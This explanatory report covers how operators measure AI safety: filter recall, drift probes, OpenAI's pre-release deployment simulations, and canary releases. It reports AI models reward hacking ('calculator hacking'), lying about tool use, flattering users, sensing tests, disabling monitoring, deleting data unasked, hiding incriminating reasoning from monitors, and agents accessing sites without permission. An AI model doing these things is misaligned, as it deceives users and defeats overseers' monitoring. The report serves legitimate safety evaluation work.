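To estimate the total, they weight each labelled exchange by the number of exchanges it represents. An exchange from the upper group counts once, and one from the lower group counts about 199 times. The reviewers find the 8 misses near the threshold but almost certainly not the other two. They estimate recall at 90 out of 98, or 92%, close to the true 90%. If 10,000 labels were spread evenly over all the passed exchanges, the estimate would usually be 100%. About one time in ten, the sample would include a single miss, which would count as 100 misses and lower the estimate to 47%.

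However, the upper limit on misses rises. If 5,000 labels from the lower group show no harm, there could still be up to about 600 misses in that group, so recall could be as low as 13%. Sampling more heavily near the threshold improves the estimate only if the misses are there.

Harmful exchanges that the filter misses often have low scores. A successful jailbreak, for example, may get a very low score because its author worked to make it look harmless. If all 10 misses had low scores, the reviewers would almost certainly find none and would estimate recall at 100%. Operators can reduce this risk by choosing some exchanges for review using a different signal, such as user complaints or a second filter of another kind, but they still need a random sample of the rest to catch what every signal missed.

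### Correcting the flag rate for errors

Another approach avoids labelling live traffic by using error rates from earlier tests. Rearranging the earlier equation for the flag rate f gives the prevalence π in terms of recall r and the false positive rate a. Epidemiologists use this formula, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (f − a) / (r − a)

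A flag rate of 0.059%, a false positive rate of 0.05% and a recall of 90% give the correct prevalence of 0.01%, or 100 harmful exchanges per million.

But the result depends on the small difference between the flag rate and the false positive rate. If the true false positive rate is 0.055%, the same flag rate implies 44 harmful exchanges, less than half the original estimate. At 0.06%, the estimate is negative. An error in recall changes the estimate much less, since a recall of 80% would give 113.

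Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.005 percentage points would take about 770,000 exchanges known to be harmless. Even then, the rate would apply only to similar traffic. Google's probe flagged harmless cybersecurity questions far more often than harmless coding requests, so a modest change in who uses a service could outweigh the correction. The estimator works better for a common disease, where most positive results are true positives.

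Labelling the 590 flags takes much less work and also deals with false positives. Once reviewers have counted 90 harmful exchanges, they can divide by the recall of 90% to get an estimated total of 100, without needing the false positive rate. The remaining weakness is the recall figure, which usually comes from test prompts and may be too high for real attacks.

Statistical guarantees for filters also depend on suitable labels. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets an alarm's threshold to keep its false alarm rate below a chosen limit. This requires labelled examples drawn from the same distribution as the live traffic. A similar guarantee about missed harm would need real harmful exchanges, and in the running example reviewers would have to read about 100,000 random exchanges to find ten harmful ones.

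A well-calibrated threshold can't make up for a filter that responds to the wrong things. In one test, the alarm used a classifier trained for that kind of data and caught nearly all the harmful outputs. In another, on conversations from a red-teaming exercise, it used Llama Guard and caught fewer than 80%, although false alarms stayed within the limit in both tests.

### Looking for drift without labels

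An operator could also try to predict the filter's errors from its internal workings. In August, Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained small probes on the activations of three open safety classifiers to estimate the probability that a classifier's decision was wrong under the operator's own policy. One probe handles items that the classifier passed, where the only possible error is a miss, and another handles those it blocked, where the only possible error is a false alarm. If a probe's estimate indicates that the decision is probably wrong, the system reverses it.

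This caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed on two public datasets. On one of them, it caught 70% of Llama Guard 3's misses but raised the share of safe items blocked from 4.9% to 8.0%. A language model supplied the labels, though the researchers also checked the results against human labels.

The probes need labels for training but can then monitor unlabelled traffic. The system raises an alarm when the number of suspected errors stays above its usual level. Sandoval and Topcu point out that a filter's block rate can't reveal a rise in misses. If attackers start using a method that the filter doesn't recognise, their requests pass and the number of blocks stays the same.

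To test the alarm, they fed Llama Guard 3 a stream of ordinary test items, then mixed in a category of harm that the probes hadn't seen in training, steadily raising its share of traffic from zero towards 30%. They ran this test ten times for each of ten categories, and the alarm went off in all 100 runs. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic.

At the first alarm, the new category typically made up 11.5% of traffic, and about 400 of its items had already arrived. That would be a very large attack, since harmful exchanges make up 0.01% of traffic in the running example and a tenfold increase would bring them only to 0.1%. An ordinary drift test, which compares the distribution of the classifier's scores with its usual one, also detected the new category in all 100 runs. It did so slightly later, when the category made up 13.4% of traffic, but raised no alarms on clean traffic.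 The probes' main advantage was therefore correcting individual errors. A probe given only the classifier's score caught far fewer misses, because the classifier had confidently rated many of them safe. Customers who use a filter through a vendor's interface usually get no more than that score.

After an alarm, the operator labels a new sample and retrains the probes. With a limited number of labels, this restored performance in 79 of 100 simulated cases, typically using 600. Sandoval and Topcu also introduced several new categories in succession, accepting each as part of normal traffic once the probes had been retrained. In two of the five sequences, a later category set off no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled a sample, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the traffic was harmless.

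In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, raised a related doubt about Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR reviewed the claim and said it wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The lower a filter's recall for a type of harm, the less an absence of flags should reassure an operator. Suppose someone gets harmful answers to ten requests in a week. If a filter catches 90% of such requests and its errors are independent, it has almost no chance of missing all ten. Llama Guard 3 had 4% recall on the indirect requests that Gemma answered, and at that rate the chance of missing all ten is about 66%. But the errors may not be independent. If all ten requests use the same jailbreak and the filter can't detect it, the filter will miss every one, even if its average recall is 90%.

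## OpenAI's replay of real conversations through unreleased models

OpenAI has tried to estimate how often a new model will misbehave before anyone uses it, whereas Meta's reviewers sample content that people have already seen. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's replay method, called *deployment simulation*. The researchers feed old ChatGPT conversations to an unreleased model and count the bad replies. After the release, they count again in live conversations to check how accurate the forecast was.

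### One new reply per conversation

The researchers start with conversations between users and the current model, after software has removed identifying information. They pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model writes the next reply, which no user sees. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These include disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. In effect, the new model runs in shadow, and the grader acts as a safety filter that labels replies but blocks nothing.

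Researchers can estimate how common a problem is from random conversations, but not from difficult test prompts. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time on OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, compared with 0.11% in live traffic.

OpenAI generates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't need to know how the user would have answered the new model. The simulation therefore can't show misbehaviour that builds up over several of the new model's replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments, but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

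The study used about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason before they answer. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls the models through OpenAI's API, the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with a file attached, and Temporary Chats, which people with bad intentions might well prefer. The live figures exclude the same traffic, so a good match between forecast and outcome is not evidence about the excluded traffic.

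### Up or down, and by how much

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common than with the previous model and which less. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the simulation can be compared with forecasts based on OpenAI's difficult prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts did so in 54%.

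Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the prompts 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16.

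The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three models), predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. The correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.88 in the published GPT-5.4 figures alone. Using GPT-5.2's live rates as the forecast instead gives 0.87.

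### Losing to a forecast of no change

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the claim that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat exactly that assumption. The data didn't support it.

They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If the forecast rate is p, and graders flag K of N live replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common kinds of misbehaviour can move this average much more than rare ones, so a few of them decided the result. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

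| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, which it correctly predicted would triple, but its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed this success. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have been almost equally accurate.

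The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. In the new forecasts, the simulation was more accurate on average than the no-change forecast, though not significantly (p = 0.20). The team then noticed that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. After the correction, the simulation was less accurate than the no-change forecast. It was still more accurate than the rates estimated from difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the team had also corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and doesn't treat the result as confirmed.

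The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones that matter for a release. But these were selected after their rates were known, which guarantees that the no-change forecast was wrong about all of them. Before a release, a manager has to decide whether a predicted rise is real or an artefact of the simulation, and the forecast for fabricated facts would have misled the manager.

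### Where the 21-fold error came from

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. It's a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

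A forecast like this can fail because the test environment differs from the real service, or because people's conversations have changed since they were recorded. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations through it in the test environment. Since the conversations came from the model's actual use, any remaining gap between the simulated and live rates came from the environment. The researchers then compared these simulated rates with the ones GPT-5.4 produced on GPT-5.2's conversations. Both runs used the same environment, so the gap between them came from the conversations.

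The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Since the two errors multiply, the environment alone must have made calculator hacking look at least eight times rarer than it was. Williams and colleagues had generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they suspect this was the main cause of the environment's error. They have since fixed it.

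Changes in the conversations mattered less, although the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI adjusts its standing instructions to a model after release, which may explain some of the weekly variation. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones would have worked better.

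### Tools that depend on the outside world

Better software can't fully solve the problem of replaying tool use accurately. When a model reads a web page or edits a file, the result depends on things that aren't in the recorded conversation and may have changed since. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, the engineers had to assume how one pedestrian would walk. Replaying an agent's session can require simulating hundreds of tool replies, each of which affects the agent's next step. Connecting the unreleased model to the real systems would be more realistic, but the model might then delete someone's data or leak a password.

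OpenAI handles this by having a second language model make up the tools' replies. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They showed a judge, also a language model, a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. The basic simulator fooled it 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator could also see the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up past tool replies, and use network services with read-only access.

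The team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so the 49.5% result may be too favorable. OpenAI later used the method on newer models with a newer judge. The simulated session won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra.

### Searching for misbehaviour that nobody has named

Because a grader counts only the kinds of misbehaviour someone has already defined, OpenAI also runs an automated audit that reads the simulated replies for new kinds. The team found that this audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knows of in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

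The researchers predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's traffic, and an audit of roughly 700,000 live conversations after the release found none. At a rate of 0.003%, that sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than 10 is about 0.5%. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most 5%.

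The calculation assumes that the audit catches every kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the sample. The evidence for this is a single retrospective success, the detection of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was the most common misaligned behaviour in the whole study. If the audit reliably caught only behaviours that occurred at least 100 times, the threshold would be nearer 0.02%. On a large service, even a rate of 0.003% would mean 30,000 cases in every billion replies.

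OpenAI doesn't expect its pre-release replays to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and targeted tests for such failures.

### Can the model tell?

Another reason to use real conversations is that a model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3, an earlier model, sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like an alignment test, and that writing this affected how often it misbehaved. During one stretch of o3's training, the share of alignment tests where it did so rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of that training was about alignment.

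Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each exchange and classify whether it was a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. It relied mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabeled came largely from people doing homework or trying out the model.

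OpenAI also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for *metagaming*, meaning thoughts about how someone might be grading or monitoring it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62 to 76% of alignment tests. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

Replays have matched real use less closely for newer models working as agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 tasks that employees had given Codex. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI notes that the comparison isn't exact, because several different models produced the original sessions, and prefers the judge's 42.6% as a measure of realism. But that figure measures how well another model can pick out the simulation, and Astra may be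 better at this than the judge. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of suspicion, according to an OpenAI summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

According to a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models become suspicious that they are being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it, and this happens in real sessions as well as simulated ones.

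### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't access ChatGPT's private logs, so the researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

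WildChat was useful even though its conversations were recorded in 2023 and 2024 with much older models. Two-thirds of them had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its live rate, although the old conversations could not have contained that behavior.

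Errors with WildChat were about 37 times as large on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents and tools as on the rest. Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### The same grader before and after

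Every rate in the study, forecast or live, is calculated from labels by the same graders. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that the graders' mistakes can't show up as forecasting error. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts, the forecast and the live rate will both be half the true rate, and they will match.

False alarms are a bigger worry at rates this low. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 5,000 would add 20 cases per 100,000 to both figures, which is more than the live rate for 10 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but says the one for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision. Having people label a sample of live replies, as Meta does with views, would show how far the graders' labels can be trusted.

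Even a perfect label would show only that a reply broke OpenAI's rules. The study forecasts how often the graders will flag replies. It doesn't measure harm, because it didn't follow what users did with the replies.

OpenAI now publishes these forecasts when it releases a model. In July 2026 it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% with GPT-5.5, and judged this acceptable. It also saw no calculator hacking in the simulation, but this is only limited reassurance because the method had badly underestimated that behaviour before. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. Instead, it checked the new simulation by having GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in its own conversations. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

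The graders for misaligned behaviour also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, they count a reply as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the claim was untrue. If a model stopped writing this down, it would get fewer flags both before and after release, even if it lied just as often.

In the replay of Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without asking, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding tasks where either model said it suspected a test made little difference. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating reasoning, so the monitor may have missed some of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could still catch many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so the fall in serious flags is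 probably at least partly real. The drop in milder flags, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, is harder to trust because these include deception and concealed uncertainty, which are difficult to tell from honest mistakes without the reasoning.

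## Canary releases at OpenAI and CrowdStrike

OpenAI's replay predicts how an unreleased model would answer, but not what people would do with the answers. A company has to give the new version to real users to find that out, and a canary release limits how many of them a fault can affect.

OpenAI and the security company CrowdStrike have both published accounts of releases that went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI tried a new version of its GPT-4o model on a small group of users, got good results, and released it, but the model flattered people. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers an update without any such trial, and the update crashed millions of computers.

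### Running a canary

The operator first chooses how much traffic to send to the new version. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* suggests starting with 1% or less for a few hours to a day, then moving to 10%, 50% and 100%. Software randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one. Each chatbot user should stay on the same version throughout, because otherwise an answer from the new model could affect that person's next message to the old one.

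The trial also has to cover the normal range of use. Google points out that some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour would miss them. Similarly, a chatbot canary run only in office hours would miss what people ask at night.

Google recommends evaluating a canary release with at most a dozen metrics, chosen for how clearly they reflect problems that users notice, such as failed requests. Even with twelve metrics, if each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release will set off at least one about 46% of the time.

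*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix tests new software by measuring the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. Two versions of the software can have the same average delay even though one makes a few viewers wait far longer, so the test compares the whole distribution of delays.

The operator also needs a rule for when to stop the test. Engineers want to check the results every day, but an ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if they use it once. Testing a harmless release at the 5% level every day for 20 days gives about a 25% chance of a false alarm. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers were checking repeatedly in this way, and built a *sequential test*, which stays valid however often anyone looks. It also lets the developer stop once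 any remaining difference is too small to matter. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) does something similar for counts of events, and gives an ethical reason for doing so, because the people in a canary experience any fault for as long as the test runs.

If the new version does worse, the operator rolls everyone back to the old one. Some companies automate this step. *Canary Release* credits IMVU with pioneering a system that monitors business metrics and rolls back a release when they get significantly worse.

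Statistically, a canary is much the same as an A/B test, which also assigns users at random to two versions. An A/B test usually measures whether a change is an improvement, and may run for weeks to detect a small one, while a canary usually checks whether the change does damage and should end as soon as it clearly does. Shadow mode doesn't expose users to the new version, so it can't show how they would react to it.

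### How long it takes to detect a doubling

A canary finds crashes quickly because they are common when something is badly broken and easy to recognise. Harmful exchanges with a chatbot are neither. In the running example, 10 exchanges in every 100,000 are harmful. Suppose a new model doubles that to 20. The number of exchanges needed in each group, n, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

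where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, which means that the test would detect a real doubling four times out of five. The table gives the results for two groups of equal size, each with 1% of a million daily exchanges.

| What the operator counts | Old version, per 100,000 | New version, per 100,000 | Exchanges per group | Days |
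|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges, with every exchange labelled perfectly | 10 | 20 | 235,000 | 24 |
| Filter triggers, unlabelled | 59 | 68 | 1,230,000 | 123 |
| Filter triggers that reviewers confirm as harmful | 9 | 18 | 262,000 | 26 |

Counting raw triggers takes five times as long as perfect labelling because each group has about 50 false positives per 100,000 exchanges, and random variation in that number hides the change. Counting triggers takes almost no work, so the operator could compare the canary with all the remaining traffic instead of another 1%. That would still take about 66 days.

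Labelling the triggers helps much more. Reviewers would need to read only about 330 exchanges to get nearly the same power as labelling all 470,000. But this works only if the filter's recall is the same for both versions. If the new model has become more willing to answer the indirectly worded requests that Karne's filters missed, most of the extra harm will not trigger the filter, and the confirmed count will barely rise.

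These figures also assume that harmful exchanges are independent. If they came in runs of five from the same person, the test would need about five times as much traffic, which would take nearly four months to collect even with perfect labels.

A one-day canary could therefore detect a tenfold rise in harmful exchanges, given good labels, but would usually miss a doubling. Running it longer would add little harm. Over 24 days, a 1% canary of a model that doubled the harm would add about 24 harmful exchanges, as many as a full release would add in six hours. The main drawback is delay, which companies that update their models every few weeks may not accept.

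### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

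Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities in areas such as maths and coding, as well as its personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new model.

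Users' approval in the trial was weak evidence that the model was good for them. Flattery tends to raise approval, so harmful flattery would have improved the metrics. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model more agreeable. The trial therefore partly measured how well the model had learned to earn those ratings. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely, but it would still have wrongly suggested that the model was good for users.

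OpenAI's own testers came closer to finding the problem. Experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some said this one's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

Graders could have followed up on the testers' unease by scoring replies from both versions for sycophancy. If the share of sycophantic replies had risen from 5% to 10%, about 430 replies from each version would have been enough to detect the increase with the same power as before. Sycophancy was probably common enough that this would have taken only an afternoon.

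After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to publish the known limitations of each update. For some releases, it planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model early and comment on it. Volunteers can describe problems that no metric covers, but they may not be the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot.

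OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update because of how the model behaved, and its account doesn't estimate how many of those people came to harm. The rollback is good evidence that the model was faulty, but the number of impulsive decisions the model encouraged is unknown.

### CrowdStrike's update to everyone at once

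CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the machine. CrowdStrike updates the program, which it calls the sensor, separately from the patterns the sensor looks for. It sends out new patterns often so that it can respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

CrowdStrike already released the sensor in stages. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that staff used each version first, followed by early adopters and then everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The patterns had no staged release, and customers' version choices didn't apply to the patterns.

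At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two patterns for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. One crashed the computers that received it, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses running critical services.

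The cause was a mismatch between 20 and 21. The definition file for this kind of pattern listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. In CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company describes how the error stayed hidden for months:

1. Earlier patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.
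2. One of the new patterns required a specific match in that field, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value.
3. The sensor didn't check whether the value existed. It read past the end of the list into memory that it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's validation program had passed the new patterns. It relied on the definition file, which specified 21 values, so a pattern that used all 21 looked correct. The company had run a stress test in March, but the test pattern also had a wildcard in the last field. CrowdStrike didn't run the July patterns through the sensor's own pattern-reading code before release.

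CrowdStrike also trusted the update because four earlier patterns of the same kind had worked on customers' machines between March and April. None of the four had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about the fault. A filter's clean log has the same weakness when the traffic hasn't yet included the kind of attack the filter misses.

A very small canary would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because the crash came as soon as Windows next reported the relevant kind of activity. Even if only 1% of the machines had crashed, a trial on 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A crashed computer can't report that it has crashed, so the operator has to count machines that stop reporting as possible failures.

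Delaying this update by a few hours would have done little harm, because CrowdStrike had sent it to gather data on possible new techniques. Staging a more urgent security update can leave the customers who have to wait exposed to new attacks, which can justify keeping the canary short. Anyone running a filter in observe-only mode faces a similar risk to CrowdStrike's, because software that only collects data can still do damage if it runs inside the system that people depend on.

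CrowdStrike has since added the missing check to the sensor, corrected the number of inputs, and begun testing every new pattern instead of only the first of its kind. New patterns now go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, which the company calls rings. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on crashes, slow performance and spikes in false detections before it continues or rolls back. Customers can also choose where and when to accept new patterns.

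*Canary Release* notes that canaries are harder to run for software installed on users' own machines, because the developer has less control over it. Rolling back is harder too. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but CrowdStrike couldn't restart those that had already crashed this way. About 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

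### Slow harms and harms to other people

The CrowdStrike fault appeared almost at once, and only on the machines that received the update. Harm from a chatbot update can appear much later and can affect people who never used the updated model. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions emotional over-reliance, which may take weeks of conversation to develop.

A canary release can warn the operator about slow harm only if it starts long enough before the full release. If the first users get a new model on Monday and everyone else gets it on Wednesday, a harm that typically takes four weeks to appear will show up in the canary group only two days before it shows up in the rest. A month-long canary would help, but GPT-4o had received five major updates in less than a year, so a harm that took several months to develop could span two or three versions of the model.

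A better way to detect slow harm is to give most people the new version, keep a small random group on the old one for several months, and then compare how the two groups are doing. The small group misses any improvements in the new version, including safety fixes, and the company has to keep the old model running. Ratings of individual answers won't show that someone has stopped seeing friends, so to compare outcomes like that, the company would have to ask users directly, with their consent, or work with researchers who can.

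Comparing canary users with everyone else can also miss harm to other people. If a canary user gets help writing a scam email, the victim is probably one of the 99% of people outside the canary. A company that compared fraud losses among users in the two groups would find no difference, even if the new model had made scams much easier. The company could instead assign each loss to the group of the user who sent the request, but it would have to trace the loss back to that user's conversation.

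A person in the canary may also discover a jailbreak and post it online, and people in the control group may find that it works on the old version too. The rates in both groups then rise, and the difference between them shrinks. Google therefore recommends checking the canary against fixed standards as well as against the control group.

Operators can reduce this mixing by assigning whole schools, companies or regions to one version, as the SCREEN sepsis trial did with hospital wards. They then have far fewer independent units to compare, so the trial has to be larger. Jailbreaks posted online would still reach both groups.

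Ordinary changes in traffic add to the difficulty when a company retrains a model in response to them. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the new version may have learned from the same data shift it is meant to correct. It adds that most work on canaries concerns software judged on engagement or technical performance, and that researchers have given little formal attention to releasing models while the data are drifting.

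### Staged releases of frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the developers of the most capable models often released them in stages, but they chose the first users for their trustworthiness rather than at random. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in June, it limited the model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* reported that there were 20 partners and that the government had approved them. The wider release was to follow within weeks.

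TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* describes a voluntary framework, set up by an executive order that month, that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing the company's customers. Anthropic also divides access by user. Its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards removed and only trusted organisations can use it.

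Limiting early access to vetted organisations keeps a powerful model away from most people who would misuse it, and gives the developer time to fix problems the partners find. But it provides little evidence about how the public will use the model, because the partners are unlikely to ask for help with fraud or confide in a chatbot, and there is no comparison group. A preview with 20 partners also provides limited evidence about similar organisations. If none of the 20 has a serious problem, the share of similar organisations that would have one could still be as high as about 14%.

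The stages can also be short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access program, then to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days". A few days is long enough to notice an outage or an easily triggered fault, but too short to notice a harm that builds up over weeks.

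The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, where developers had expected major announcements. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in internal tests the model hadn't done well enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what work it had done. In 2025, OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts about the model's behaviour. The cancellation fits its later promise to let such problems block a release. It also followed several incidents in which agents built on OpenAI's models had accessed websites without permission.

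Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, became available on 17 November to developers and several groups of paying and educational users. OpenAI may have tried it on a small share of users beforehand, as it did with the GPT-4o update. Whether such a trial could have revealed harm would depend on what the company measured and how long it waited.

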